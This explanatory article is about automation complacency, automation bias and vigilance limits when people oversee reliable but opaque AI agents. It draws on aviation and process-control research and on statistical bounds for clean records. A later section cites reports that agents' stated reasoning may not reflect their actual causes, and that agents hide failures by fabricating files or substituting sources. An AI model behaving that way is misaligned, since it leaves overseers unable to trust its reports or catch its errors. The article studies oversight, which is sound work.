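# Automation complacency and delayed failure in highly competent, opaque AI systems

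## What automation complacency and delayed failure are

Automation complacency is the habit of monitoring an automated system less closely than the likelihood and severity of its errors warrant, usually after the system has performed well for some time. Researchers have studied it for decades in cockpits and control rooms, and it is now relevant to anyone who supervises an AI system. It does the most damage when errors are rare and their harm builds slowly, because many errors can accumulate before anyone notices the first.

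In an invented example, an insurance company's claims office uses an AI system that decides 1,000 cases a day and gets 998 right. It wrongly refuses the other two because it treats a customer's change of address as a gap in cover. Each of these customers gets a polite letter of refusal, and the company discovers the mistakes only when customers appeal, months later. One employee, the *overseer*, is responsible for watching, approving or correcting what the system does.

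The system is an *AI agent*, meaning an AI model that uses tools to carry out a task in many steps, with little direction between them. It opens the claim form, looks up the policy, requests a medical record and writes the letter. It is also an *opaque controller*, an automated system that chooses or carries out actions and whose overseers cannot inspect its workings well enough to predict its errors. The overseer can read the reason printed in each letter, but she cannot tell from it which claim the system will get wrong next. The *degree of automation*, or how much of a task the system takes over, is high here, but would be low if software only gathered the documents and a clerk decided.

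A wrong refusal is a *silent failure* because it sets off no alarm, fails no check and looks like any other letter. If the bank rejected a batch of payments, that would be a *visible failure*, because the office would know the same day. The *detection lag* is the time between an error and when someone able to act recognises it. For the wrong refusals, it lasts months.

The office's *routine performance*, the joint performance of person and system while the automation works as intended, is excellent. Its *failure performance*, how well the person detects or handles automation failures, is zero because the overseer caught neither error. Her manager may track the share of decisions that she overturns. That share is a *proxy metric*, a measured quantity that stands in for the outcome people care about. A share near zero is equally consistent with an accurate system and an inattentive overseer.

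Her options are poor. If she had to approve every decision, she would have under 29 seconds for each in an eight-hour day and would risk *approval fatigue*, in which a person who must approve many requests pays less attention to each one. If she read 20 files a day at random, she would come across a wrong refusal about once in 25 working days, and would recognise it only if the file held some sign of the mistake.

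### Complacency and automation bias

Complacency, as defined above, is behaviour that falls short of a standard. Reading 20 files a day out of 1,000 may be sensible if errors are easy to correct, but far too little if a wrong refusal means someone misses an operation. Other definitions describe a state of mind. *Nothing Can Go Wrong* (Gawron, 2019), a research review for the MITRE Corporation, cites the definition that NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System uses, in which complacent people are satisfied with themselves, take it for granted without good reason that the system is in order, and may therefore stop watching closely.

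*Automation bias* means following an automated system's recommendation, or failing to act because it raised no alert, despite available evidence that the system is wrong. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses the term similarly, to mean relying too much on automated outputs and discounting information that contradicts them. According to the report, people follow bad advice either because they overlook signs that something is wrong or because they think the machine's judgement is better than their own.

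Complacency and automation bias can lead to the same missed error, so the outcome alone does not show which one caused it. An overseer who approves a wrong refusal without opening the file that disproves it shows both. She can be complacent even when the system makes no mistakes, but automation bias requires a wrong output or a missing alert, along with evidence that the system is wrong. She can also show automation bias without complacency if she reads every page carefully and still defers to the system.

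*Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (Cymek, Jahn and Manzey, 2016) draws on earlier research to describe how reliable automation can lead to human error. As people gain experience with a highly reliable system, they check it less, which the literature calls learned carelessness. They then lose *situation awareness*, which means knowing the current state of the process and being able to predict what it will do next. When the automation fails, they either follow a false instruction (an error of commission) or do nothing about a problem it did not flag (an error of omission).

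Some researchers object to the word "complacency", which sounds like blame. In *Human factors and folk models*, Dekker and Hollnagel (2004) used it as their main example of a folk model, an everyday notion treated as a scientific one. They argued that it substitutes one label for another, is hard to falsify and gets applied to situations it was never meant to cover. The reasoning is circular if a pilot is said to have missed a warning because he was complacent, and the only evidence of his complacency is that he missed it. They proposed that researchers pay less attention to inferred states of mind and more to what people do.

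Some evidence counts against treating complacency as a defect of character. *Flight-Deck Automation*, a NASA paper by Wiener and Curry (1980), includes a letter from an airline training manager who had noticed "inactivity or complacency" in co-pilots after only eight or nine months on a highly automated airliner. The manager described these co-pilots as conscientious and above average. But Gawron describes a study in which people monitored automation worse if they had scored high on a questionnaire meant to measure potential for complacency. These high scorers also did worse at a manual task and were more prone to boredom, so the score may partly measure general inattentiveness.

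Researchers can avoid the circularity by recording checking directly. Cymek and colleagues, for example, counted the trials in which a participant opened both readings needed to verify the automation. This answers only part of the objection, because someone must still decide how much checking would have been enough.

### Three ways a failure stays hidden

Suppose proof of the insurance customer's continuous cover exists. Whether the signal is absent, unread or dismissed depends on where that proof is and what the overseer does about it.

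The signal is *absent* if the proof sits in a database she cannot open and the file in front of her looks complete. She could not have found the error however diligent she was. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described an industrial version, in which automatic control "camouflages" a fault by working against its effects. If a tank has a slow leak, the controller opens the inlet valve a little further to keep the level on target, so an operator who can see only the level sees nothing wrong. The level starts to drop only when the valve is fully open, and by then the leak may be beyond control. Bainbridge concluded that "automatic systems should fail obviously".

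The signal is *unread* if the proof is on page six of the file and she does not turn to that page. In December 1972, the crew of an Eastern Airlines jet near Miami were so preoccupied with a faulty landing-gear light that they did not notice the autopilot had disengaged. Wiener and Curry recount that the aircraft descended slowly into the ground with its instruments working, and that the cockpit voice recorder picked up an altitude alert chime. An unread signal does not prove complacency. In the incident reports that Gawron reviews, pilots most often failed to monitor because another task distracted them.

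The signal is *dismissed* if she reads page six, sees the conflict and assumes that the system has information she lacks. People also dismiss warnings after repeated false alarms. Wiener and Curry report that pilots often denounced the ground proximity warning system, which alerts a crew flying too close to terrain, for its false alarms. They also describe an airliner on which it went off three times during an approach that was far too fast. The captain landed anyway, and the plane ran off the end of the runway. The captain may have dismissed the warnings, but US accident investigators gave the probable cause as the captain's complete lack of awareness of speed and descent, which would be closer to an unread signal. Distinguishing the two requires evidence of what the person noticed, which may not exist after an accident.

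Complacency can explain unread signals, and automation bias can explain dismissed signals and some unread ones. Neither explains an absent signal, because the overseer had nothing to see. A failure can also move from one group to another. Once the first appeals reach another department, for example, the signal goes from absent to unread, because it now exists but the overseer isn't the one who reads the appeals. Later sections sort their cases by whether the signal was absent, unread or dismissed.

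### Competence, opacity and delay

Competence, opacity and delayed failure each do little harm on their own. A lift is very reliable and nobody watches it, but when it fails, it stops between floors and the passengers call for help. Dictation software is opaque to nearly everyone who uses it, but its mistakes appear on the screen as the speaker talks. Rust damages a bridge slowly, but engineers know where it starts and roughly how fast it spreads, so they schedule inspections.

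The claims system has all three properties, and they interact. It is competent, so it makes few errors, and checking its work seldom finds one. One expert in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 specialists, said that people lose their suspicion of generative AI because it is "nearly accurate". This is one person's opinion, but it agrees with Bainbridge's observation that operators do not monitor automation effectively after it has worked acceptably for a long time.

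Because the system is opaque, nobody can tell the overseer which files are risky, so she cannot save her effort for those. The supplier cannot rule out particular errors in advance either. Bengio and colleagues note that computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantifiable assurances that an AI system will avoid specific harmful behaviours.

Delay adds to the damage. If appeals take six months, about 250 wrong refusals will have gone out before the first one is returned on appeal. Delay also misleads the overseer. For those six months, all 1,000 decisions she sees each day appear correct, and a reasonable person would conclude that the system needs less checking than it does. The company's incentives weaken too. Bengio and colleagues observe that private actors have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace.

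*The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) applies this reasoning to AI models that, when given a narrow task, leave out safety-critical findings they would otherwise report. The paper predicts that high scores will make users complacent and that the omissions will go unchallenged. It measured the omissions but inferred the complacency from older research on automation.

### From radar watch to approving an agent's work

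Systematic research on monitoring began during the Second World War. British airborne radar observers flew long patrols over the Bay of Biscay, watching their screens for blips from German submarines. Though well trained and clearly motivated, they missed more blips as the watch went on. The Royal Air Force asked Norman Mackworth to investigate. According to Shalev in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, the aim was to find the best length for a shift. Mackworth had volunteers watch a pointer on a simulated display for occasional signals, and confirmed that people detect fewer rare signals as a watch goes on, an effect called the *vigilance decrement*.

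*Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter of the US National Academies' book *Workload Transition*, puts that first decline at about 10 percent within half an hour. Two of its other findings are relevant to the claims office. People detect signals less accurately when signals are scarcer, and much of the decrement reflects a growing reluctance to report signals, perhaps because watchers have learned how rare they are, rather than a reduced ability to perceive them. The vigilance decrement differs from complacency in that it sets in within minutes on a single watch, while a fully rested overseer can be complacent at the start of a shift.

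By 1980 microprocessors had made it feasible to automate much of what pilots did by hand, and Wiener and Curry asked whether airlines should. They acknowledged automation's benefits, noting that accidents in which aircraft hit terrain had fallen dramatically since the US Congress mandated ground proximity warnings in 1974. But the pilot's job was shifting toward monitoring, and they collected incidents in which the monitoring failed. They describe these incidents briefly as illustrations and don't estimate how often such failures happened.

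Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, turned observations of this kind into an argument about design. She used "irony" to mean a combination of circumstances that produces the direct opposite of what one might expect. Designers may consider the human operator unreliable and try to remove the operator from the system, but they still leave the operator every task they do not know how to automate. The operator must monitor the automation and take over when it fails, and automation makes both tasks harder.

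Operators need practice to take over well. Those who have only watched for months may overcorrect when they take the controls and set the process swinging around its target. Their knowledge of the plant fades too, since people most easily recall what they use often. They also lack an up-to-date picture of the process. Bainbridge noted that operators of manually run plants would come in a quarter to half an hour early to get a feel for what the plant was doing, but someone responding to an alarm doesn't have that time. The plant is probably already behaving oddly when the alarm sounds, so an operator who is out of practice needs more skill than usual.

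She took from Mackworth's work that nobody can watch effectively for rare events for more than about half an hour, so alarms must do the monitoring and somebody must notice when an alarm has failed. Requiring operators to keep a log is a weak remedy, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The most serious problem she raised is that a company installs a computer because it makes certain decisions better than the operator, and then asks the operator to check those decisions. She called this "an impossible task". The operator cannot rework the decisions in the time available and can only judge whether they look acceptable. If human judgement was inadequate for making the decisions, it is a poor guide to which of them to accept. Her last irony was that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the greatest investment in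 operator training.

Bainbridge's paper is five pages long and reports no new experiment. One of its anecdotes is evidence against complacency, since operators at one plant would switch the process to manual at night unless managers were present. The paper's points about emergencies apply much less to a claims office, which can usually leave a difficult file until the next day. Its point about judgement probably applies more strongly, because Bainbridge was writing about computers that follow rules someone could specify in full, and nobody can do that for an opaque AI model. *The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) extends her idea to the human factors profession, whose standard solutions include training, procedures and more automation.

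A clerk or programmer who used to produce each piece of work now reviews what an AI agent has produced and either approves it or sends it back. Bengio and colleagues report growing use of agents that run with reduced human oversight, and accumulating evidence of automation bias among people working with generative AI. Unlike the radar observer, who waited in front of a nearly empty screen, the person approving an agent's work must answer requests all day, almost all of which should be approved.

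### The kinds of evidence

Theory can explain why a sensible person would check a reliable system less, and predict when, but it cannot show that real overseers behave that way. Statistical analysis can calculate how many errors a good record could hide. Laboratory experimenters plant the failures themselves, so they know which failures participants could have found and can count how many participants checked. However, the participants are often students who have only just started using the system. Pooled experiments help to show whether a result depends on one set-up or on inexperienced participants. Controlled experiments with AI assistants and agents study the same questions in current tools.

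Usage records, clinical data and surveys show what overseers do on ordinary days, but usually not which unchecked outputs were wrong. Accident investigators can reconstruct a single failure in detail, but they see only the cases that ended badly. Public inquiries and audits are the best sources on harm that took months or years to surface, which is longer than any experiment runs. Tests of remedies can also show whether errors were detectable. If people catch more errors when they are made to open the file, then the file contained signs of those errors.

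## Theory: why people check a reliable system less

Checking takes time, and most checks of a reliable system find nothing, so an overseer who checks less as the system improves may be behaving sensibly. A simple cost comparison gives the point at which a check stops being worthwhile. Let *p* be the chance that an output is wrong, *d* the chance that a check finds the error if there is one, *L* the loss that finding it would prevent, and *c* the cost of the check. Checking pays when

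*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

Suppose a check takes two minutes and catches four errors in five, and the office also measures the loss from an error in minutes of work. If one output in 20 is wrong, checking is worthwhile when an error would waste more than 50 minutes, because 2 ÷ (0.05 × 0.8) = 50. If one in 1,000 is wrong, the break-even loss rises to 2,500 minutes, or about 42 hours. An overseer could therefore be right to read everything when the system was poor and very little now that it is good. In the claims office, where one decision in 500 is wrong, the break-even loss is 1,250 minutes, which is probably longer than it takes to correct a wrongly refused claim for a broken window.

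### How a sensible overseer goes wrong

The overseer has to estimate *p* herself from the errors she sees. If nine errors in ten are silent, her estimate will be ten times too low, for example 1 in 1,000 when the true rate is 1 in 100. She will then skip the check on every case where an error would lose between 250 and 2,500 minutes, although on average those checks would save more time than they take. When an error would lose 1,000 minutes, a two-minute check saves eight minutes on average, but she thinks it saves less than one. Her calculation is correct apart from the error rate she puts into it. Checking less also means that she finds fewer errors, so she has little chance to correct her estimate.

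This assumes that a check would have found the silent errors. Suppose instead that nine errors in ten leave no trace in the file. The true *p* is still ten times her estimate, but *d*, averaged over all errors, is a tenth of what she thinks, so their product matches her estimate. She is therefore right to skip the check, although the company is still losing ten times what she believes.

The formula also values each error separately, but the errors in the claims office share a cause. If each wrong refusal takes 300 minutes to put right, a check on the first day saves about half a minute on average, counting only the error it might catch. But finding that error might lead the office to fix the address fault, preventing about 250 more wrong refusals over six months. The same check would then save up to two hours on average, or less if one bad letter is not enough to reveal the pattern. The overseer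 also has less incentive to check, because the check takes two minutes of their own time while the customer bears much of the loss from an error.

Similar arithmetic applies to how she interprets a clue. An odd date might appear 100 times as often in wrongly decided files as in correct ones. If one decision in 20 is wrong, a file with that date has an 84 percent chance of being wrong. If one in 1,000 is wrong, the chance is only 9 percent, and she could reasonably assume that the date has an innocent explanation. But if she believes the rate is 1 in 1,000 when it is really 1 in 100, she will put the chance of error at about 9 percent when it is about 50 percent. A mistaken estimate of *p* can therefore lead her to dismiss signals she has found, as well as to leave others unread.

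### How much monitoring would have been enough

An overseer who checks at the best possible rate will still miss failures. If reading 20 files in 1,000 is the right amount, she will miss at least 98 percent of the errors. Moray and Inagaki (2000) used this point to object to the complacency literature, arguing that a missed failure shows complacency only if the person monitored less than an optimal observer would have. The aviation consultancy Aerossurance, in *Complacency*, quotes them as saying that "so-called complacent behaviour may rather be the fault of poor systems design".

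For some tasks, the optimal rate of checking can be defined precisely. Sampling theory implies that an observer following a dial whose reading fluctuates at up to *W* cycles a second must look at it at least 2*W* times a second, so a slow dial needs few looks. In practice, people look more often when a pointer is moving fast or nearing its limit, so they can miss a fault that develops while a controller holds the pointer steady.

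To answer Moray and Inagaki, an experimenter would have to record when each participant looked, fix the error rates and what participants lose by looking or by missing an error so that the best rate of looking can be calculated, and show that participants looked less often than that. Telling participants these values would also help, because otherwise they might look too rarely through a mistaken estimate of *p* rather than through carelessness.

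Bagheri and Jamieson (2004), in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, attempted this kind of calculation with a model that scores how efficiently people divide their attention in a flight simulation where one of several tasks is automated. They applied it to previously reported results. People using consistently reliable automation monitored less efficiently than was optimal, but their monitoring improved over time, whereas complacency should have made it worse. Their poor monitoring may have been a sign that they were still learning the task.

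In their model, the best level of sampling is also the same however reliable the automation is. That conflicts with the simple formula above, in which a lower *p* always justifies less checking. The optimum depends on what the modeller counts as a cost, so judging whether someone is complacent requires a sound cost function.

### From good experience to less attention

The comparison above assumes that people decide whether to check, but they may also gradually check less without deciding to. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews experiments on complacency and automation bias, which researchers had usually studied separately, and proposes a single model of both.

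The model starts with what Parasuraman and Manzey call complacency potential, a person's readiness to leave a system unwatched. This depends partly on the person, including her attitude to technology, and partly on how reliable and consistent the system has been. The situation then affects whether she acts on that readiness. She may watch a trusted system anyway if she has nothing else to do, but she is likely to turn to other work if it is waiting. In the experiments, complacency appears when manual tasks compete with the automated one.

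She may then skip some of the readings she needs to verify the automation, or look at all of them without absorbing what they show. Either way, her situation awareness declines, but the effect isn't visible until the automation is wrong.

Two feedback loops connect these outcomes to her next decision. In the first, called learned carelessness, she becomes readier to skip a check each time she skips one and nothing bad happens. In the second, she trusts the automation less and checks more each time she sees it fail. With a reliable system, she has hundreds of reassuring experiences for each alarming one, and the silent failures are among the reassuring ones.

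*Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010) tested both loops with 88 engineering students who supervised a simulated spacecraft life-support system. An automated aid diagnosed each fault, and the students could open the underlying readings to verify the diagnosis. The experimenters told them that the aid was highly reliable but imperfect and that they should always cross-check it. The aid gave half the students a wrong diagnosis at the start, and it gave all of them a wrong one at the end, after either five or 20 correct ones.

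One early failure by the aid had a lasting effect. In the longer sessions, students who had experienced it opened 97.4 percent of the readings needed to verify the aid's correct diagnoses, compared with 92.0 percent for the others. Their trust recovered slowly and stayed below the other group's up to the final failure. Across all the sessions, two of the 44 students with an early failure followed the aid's wrong diagnosis at the end, compared with nine of the 44 without one.

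The evidence for the reassuring loop was weaker. Trust rose during a run of correct advice, but the students did not open significantly fewer readings as the session went on. A longer good record did not lead to more errors either. Among students who had seen no early failure, six of 22 followed the wrong diagnosis after five correct ones, and three of 22 did so after 20 correct ones. Two hours may be too short for this kind of carelessness to develop. The students may also have already relaxed during practice, when the aid was always right.

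Reichenbach and colleagues also looked at how the 11 students had gone wrong. Six had not opened all the readings they needed. The other five had, but four of them seemed to have had little or no awareness of what the readings showed. The fifth apparently noticed the contradiction and discounted it. This complicates the answer to Moray and Inagaki, because a record of what someone opened can overstate how much they monitored.

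### Why attention fades

Parasuraman and Manzey's account of complacency applies to people with several tasks. The vigilance decrement also affects people whose only task is to watch. Buckley and colleagues (2016) note two competing theories of such lapses.

One theory is that watchers are understimulated. So little happens that their arousal falls and their minds wander. The other is that they become mentally fatigued, because looking for a rare signal takes continuous effort that a person cannot keep up. *The vigilance decrement reflects limitations in effortful attention, not mindlessness* (Grier et al., 2003) cites studies in which watchers reported a high workload for these tedious tasks on the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire about perceived mental workload. This counts against the idea that watching is too easy, but it does not rule out understimulation, since forcing oneself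 to attend to something boring is also tiring.

Young and Stanton, in *Attention and automation*, offer a different explanation of why too little work harms performance. They propose that a person's attentional capacity shrinks to fit the demands on it. If so, an overseer whose system suddenly fails has less attention available than if she had been busy all along.

The theories suggest different remedies, rest for a fatigued watcher and more to do for an understimulated one. Fatigue seems the better fit for someone who approves an AI agent's requests all day, since she is rarely short of activity, although both theories were meant to explain watching tasks, which differ from approving requests. In the break-even comparison, fatigue lowers *d*. If a tired overseer finds only two errors in five, the break-even loss at an error rate of 1 in 1,000 doubles to 5,000 minutes. She may then be right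 to check less, but the office would do better to let her rest.

More effort or more watchers may not solve the problem. Sharpe and Tyndall (2025) argue in *The Sustained Attention Paradox* that perfect vigilance is fundamentally impossible, although their paper is a theoretical commentary and reports no new experiment. In *Vigilance impossible*, Casner and Schooler (2015) describe a crash at San Francisco in which none of the four pilots in the cockpit noticed the falling airspeed on an instrument directly in front of them.

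### When watching is not enough

Norman (1989), in *The "Problem" of Automation*, attributed poor oversight to the design of the automation, whereas theories of attention attribute it to the overseer. He argued that people blame accidents on too much automation when the real problem is that the automation gives its operators too little feedback about what it is doing.

One of Norman's cases comes from a 1987 incident report. An airliner was cruising at 35,000 feet when the second officer noticed the fuel level dropping in a tank that should not have been supplying the engines. The captain sent him to look out of a cabin window, and then saw that the control wheel was turned to the right. Fuel was pouring from the wing, and the autopilot had been turning the wheel to offset the growing imbalance. The wheel was in plain view, but none of the three crew members had noticed it until the second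 officer mentioned the fuel reading. Norman later joined an informal re-enactment in a simulator, where the second officer missed the wheel again despite having read the report. The wheel's movement was such a faint signal that it is hardly fair to say the crew failed to read it.

Norman asked readers to imagine the same flight with a human first officer at the controls. The first officer would probably have remarked that he was having to correct more and more, and the crew would have started looking for a reason. Norman thought designers leave out such feedback because an automatic controller works well without it. He wanted continual, unobtrusive commentary rather than more alarms, which were already too numerous and unreliable, but he admitted that nobody yet knew how to build it. In his view, automation was powerful enough to take over from people but not to handle every abnormality or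 explain its actions, so designers should make it either more or less intelligent.

Norman's comparison with the first officer is a thought experiment, but one of his real cases shows that human colleagues can be as uninformative as automation. In 1979 a commuter aircraft crashed on Cape Cod after its captain became incapacitated during the approach. The first officer said that they were too low and got no reply, but this captain seldom replied to anything, so the silence did not seem unusual. Norman used the crash to show that poor feedback can be fatal even without automation. It also suggests that a human partner helps only if that partner normally talks.

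In a later essay on self-driving cars, Norman summarised his argument differently, writing that automation is most dangerous when it is "mostly there" because supervisors learn to be complacent. The two explanations are compatible, since a controller that offsets a fault without reporting it both hides the problem and gives its operators another reason to trust it.

Unlike the autopilots of the 1980s, an AI agent can give a running commentary on its actions in ordinary language, but the overseer may not be able to rely on it. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, cite research showing that agents' stated reasoning may not reflect what drove their actions and that their reports can conceal failures. They add that agents produce plans, tool calls and intermediate results faster than anyone can meaningfully review them.

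The mathematician Norbert Wiener (not the Wiener of Wiener and Curry) worried about speed three decades before Norman. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he accepted that people might eventually be able to understand any machine they built. But the machine might finish its task long before they understood it, so their criticism would come too late to matter. He drew on checkers (draughts) programs that could beat the person who programmed them after 10 to 20 hours of learning.

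He argued that being able to switch a machine off is not enough, because people also need to know when to do it. He compared people without that knowledge to a patient whose muscles work but who cannot stand because he cannot feel where his limbs are. His industrial example is a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. The owner could have been attentive throughout those six months, but he lacked timely information about whether anyone wanted the bottles.

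A check can't prevent harm that has already happened, so *d* must be the chance of finding the error in time. Checking a wrongly worded letter the next day may be soon enough, but for an irreversible payment *d* is zero unless the check comes before the payment. Norbert Wiener concluded that if people cannot intervene in time, they had better be sure that the purpose they give the machine is the one they really want.

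### Whether a system can be reliable enough

If people cannot monitor a system well, one answer may be to make it reliable enough not to need monitoring. On this view, complacency is a problem only for systems of middling reliability, because people stay alert to an obviously poor system and their inattention to a nearly perfect one does little harm. Drivers, for example, ignore their automatic gearboxes, and nobody proposes training them to pay more attention. The usual threshold for leaving a system unmonitored is that it should make considerably fewer errors than a competent human would.

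The argument works for gearboxes, whose faults are usually obvious and do limited damage. It fails if "reliable enough" refers only to the number of errors. Suppose human clerks make 20 errors in every 1,000 decisions and each error takes an hour to fix, for a total of 20 hours. A system that makes one error in 1,000 decisions makes a twentieth as many, but if that error takes 100 hours to fix, the total is five times as high. Such errors are plausible when a system fails in ways that a person would not, or repeats one mistake across thousands of offices.

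Checking can still be worthwhile when errors are very rare, if they are bad enough. At one error in a million, a two-minute check with *d* at 0.8 is worthwhile when the loss from an error exceeds 2.5 million minutes, or more than 20 years of one person's working time. An error that causes a death or bankrupts a company could easily exceed that loss.

However, checking a million outputs would take about 17 working years and would find, on average, fewer than one error. Nobody would stay attentive that long, so *d* would fall below 0.8. For very rare and very costly errors, the cost comparison can therefore favor checks that, as Bainbridge warned, people cannot do well. High reliability makes complacency harmless only when the remaining errors cost little or are easy to reverse. Relying on high reliability also requires knowing the true error rate, including silent errors.

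### Whether overseeing wears down the overseer

So far *p* and *d* have been properties of a system and of the person checking it. Mitchell and colleagues argue that overseeing an AI agent "degrades the overseer" and eventually changes the system too.

People who hand tasks to an AI system lose practice and lose track of what it is doing, like Bainbridge's plant operators. They also get less practice at weighing evidence and fall back on shortcuts, such as taking fluent writing as a sign of accuracy.

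Training can make errors harder to notice. Developers commonly train language models on human feedback, and they often evaluate deployed agents by task completion and user approval. A tired overseer may approve any plan that reads well. If developers count that approval as a success, training will favour confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim. The chance that the next overseer's check catches an error, *d*, then falls, while the chance of an error, *p*, may not. Because the overseer finds fewer errors, she concludes that *p* has fallen too and sees less reason to check.

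The later steps of the argument have weaker evidence. For the loss of skill, Mitchell and colleagues cite studies of deskilling and weaker critical thinking among people who use AI, along with early evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who write essays with a language model. But those people were using AI for their own work, not supervising an agent. For the shortcuts, they cite research on experienced developers who treated a coding agent's plan as an accurate guide to what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. This research describes how people oversee agents now, but it does not establish that they used to do it better or that overseeing agents made them worse at it. A more persuasive study would test the same overseers without AI before and after several months of supervising agents.

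There is no direct evidence yet for the training loop, which Mitchell and colleagues label "potential". Its parts are plausible. They cite findings that people prefer and trust models that agree with them too readily, and that agents sometimes hide failures by fabricating files or substituting sources. But none of the work they cite shows that approvals from tired overseers make a later agent harder to oversee. A researcher could test this by training one copy of a model on approvals from rested overseers and another on approvals from exhausted ones, then comparing how many errors a fresh group catches in each. The growing use of AI-generated feedback in training also complicates the prediction, because it would reduce the influence of both careless and careful human approvals.

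Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that the effects are modest and that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user must authorise while a long plan is under way. This is a good reason to expect adaptation to be harder, but only observation over time can show whether people fail to adapt. Mitchell and colleagues also cite developers who say they find the work stultifying, which is evidence of how overseeing feels but only indirect evidence of how many errors developers miss.

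## Statistical analysis: what a good performance record can hide

Overseers usually start with a system's record when they estimate how often it goes wrong. A clean record only puts an upper limit on the error rate, and that limit is often higher than people expect, particularly when errors take months to show. Overseers may feel entitled to stop watching a system with a long, clean record, but they are only sometimes right.

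### The rule of three

Suppose a system has handled *n* cases without a failure. If every case has the same chance *p* of failing, independently of the others, the chance of a clean run is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A high *p* makes a clean run unlikely, so a clean run is evidence against a high *p*. The usual convention is to look for the value of *p* at which a run this clean would happen only one time in 20:

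(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

By the rule of three, if a system has no failures in *n* cases, the 95 percent upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/*n*. That is 0.3 percent after 1,000 cases and 0.03 percent after 10,000. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*.

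In the claims office, where one decision in 500 is a wrong refusal, an overseer who has read 500 files has a 37 percent chance of having seen no wrong refusals. If she has seen none, she can say under the rule that the error rate is probably below 0.6 percent, which is three times the true rate.

As Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, 95 percent confidence means that if the true failure rate were above the bound, a run this clean would have had at most a 5 percent chance of happening. It does not mean that the true rate has a 95 percent chance of being below the bound, because that probability also depends on what the observer believed beforehand.

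In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) calculated how likely an observer with no prior opinion about a system's failure rate should think it is to keep running without failure. If the system has run for a period *t* without failing, the observer should give it a *t*/(*t* + *s*) chance of running for a further period *s* without failing. For example, after 1,000 hours without a failure, the observer should give it only a 50% chance of running another 1,000 hours without one.

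### How the assumptions break

The derivation multiplies the same probability *n* times, which is correct only if the cases are independent. Errors in the claims office are not independent, because they share a cause. Suppose 3,000 clean claims came from 30 towns, and a fault in the address register spoils either all of a town's claims or none. The office then has only 30 independent observations. It can conclude that the fault affects fewer than about 10 percent of towns, a much weaker conclusion than an error rate below 0.1 percent.

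The rule of three also fails when a system is chosen because of its clean record. If a supplier tests 100 versions on 300 cases each, and every version has a true error rate of 1.5 percent, about one version should make no errors by luck. The supplier will naturally sell that one, and the rule will give an upper bound of 1 percent for its error rate, which is below the true rate of 1.5 percent.

The rule also requires that nothing important changes between the record and the next case. Littlewood and Strigini point out that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another, and that nobody knew how to convert a reliability figure from one environment to another. An AI agent's environment changes often. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) says that an altered tool format, an updated document collection or an overbroad permission can undermine an otherwise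 capable model. It argues that a reliability claim is meaningful only with a definition of failure, a specified range of operating conditions and documented evidence. Repairs are changes too. Littlewood and Strigini note that a bad fix can make a program worse by any amount, so confidence in the repaired version has to come partly from a new failure-free run.

Finally, the bound holds only if someone was able to see the failures. If only one error in ten is ever detected, 10,000 apparently clean cases provide only as much evidence as 1,000 fully checked ones, and the bound rises from 0.03 to 0.3 percent. If the errors cannot be detected at all, the record gives no bound. More testing does not fix this. When Littlewood and Strigini returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they observed that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible. The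 main doubt was now whether the test set-up and the procedure for judging answers right or wrong could be trusted.

### Errors that have not surfaced yet

When errors are discovered late, fewer cases count as evidence of good performance, often without anyone noticing. Suppose the office decides 10,000 cases, spread evenly over 12 months, and a wrong decision is discovered nine months after it is made. At the end of the year nobody has complained, so a manager applies the rule of three to all 10,000 cases and gets an upper bound of 0.03 percent on the error rate.

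Only the 2,500 cases from the first three months are old enough for an error to have surfaced, so the bound is 3/2,500, or 0.12 percent. The record is therefore compatible with up to 12 wrong decisions in the year's work, while the manager thinks the limit is three. Three months earlier, the office had decided 7,500 cases, but none were old enough to be informative.

Because real delays vary, the calculation can weight each case by the chance that an error in it would have surfaced by now. If half of all errors surface after three months and half after nine, the 2,500 oldest cases count in full, the 5,000 cases between three and nine months old count as half each, and newer cases don't count. The total is 5,000 and the bound is 0.06 percent. If only one in ten errors ever surfaces, and those that do take nine months, the total is 250 and the bound is 1.2 percent.

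Rapid growth makes the problem worse because a larger share of the cases is recent. If the office had doubled its caseload every quarter, only about 670 of its 10,000 cases would date from the first three months, and the bound would be 0.45 percent. If the supplier also replaced the model in month four, all the informative cases would come from the old model, and the new model's nine months of work would provide no evidence about slow errors.

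### Proving very low failure rates

Engineers ran into the limits of failure-free records long before AI agents, because aviation rules required failure rates too low to confirm by testing. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered a requirement that the chance of failure on a ten-hour flight be at most one in a billion. A system that just meets this requirement fails on average once in 10 billion hours. Observing the first failure would take an average of about 1.14 million years with one copy running, and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

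Debugging does not remove the need for very long testing. Faults that cause frequent failures appear early and get fixed, so the ones that remain are those that testing is worst at finding. Butler and Finelli fitted curves to the falling failure rates of six experimental programs as bugs were removed, and extrapolated. For one program, they found that the last of the 23 bugs that had to be removed would take about 340,000 years of testing to appear. Littlewood and Strigini show the same diminishing returns in data from a command and control system. Between the 40th and 130th failures, the estimated mean time to the next failure rose 3.7-fold, while the total testing time rose nearly 12-fold.

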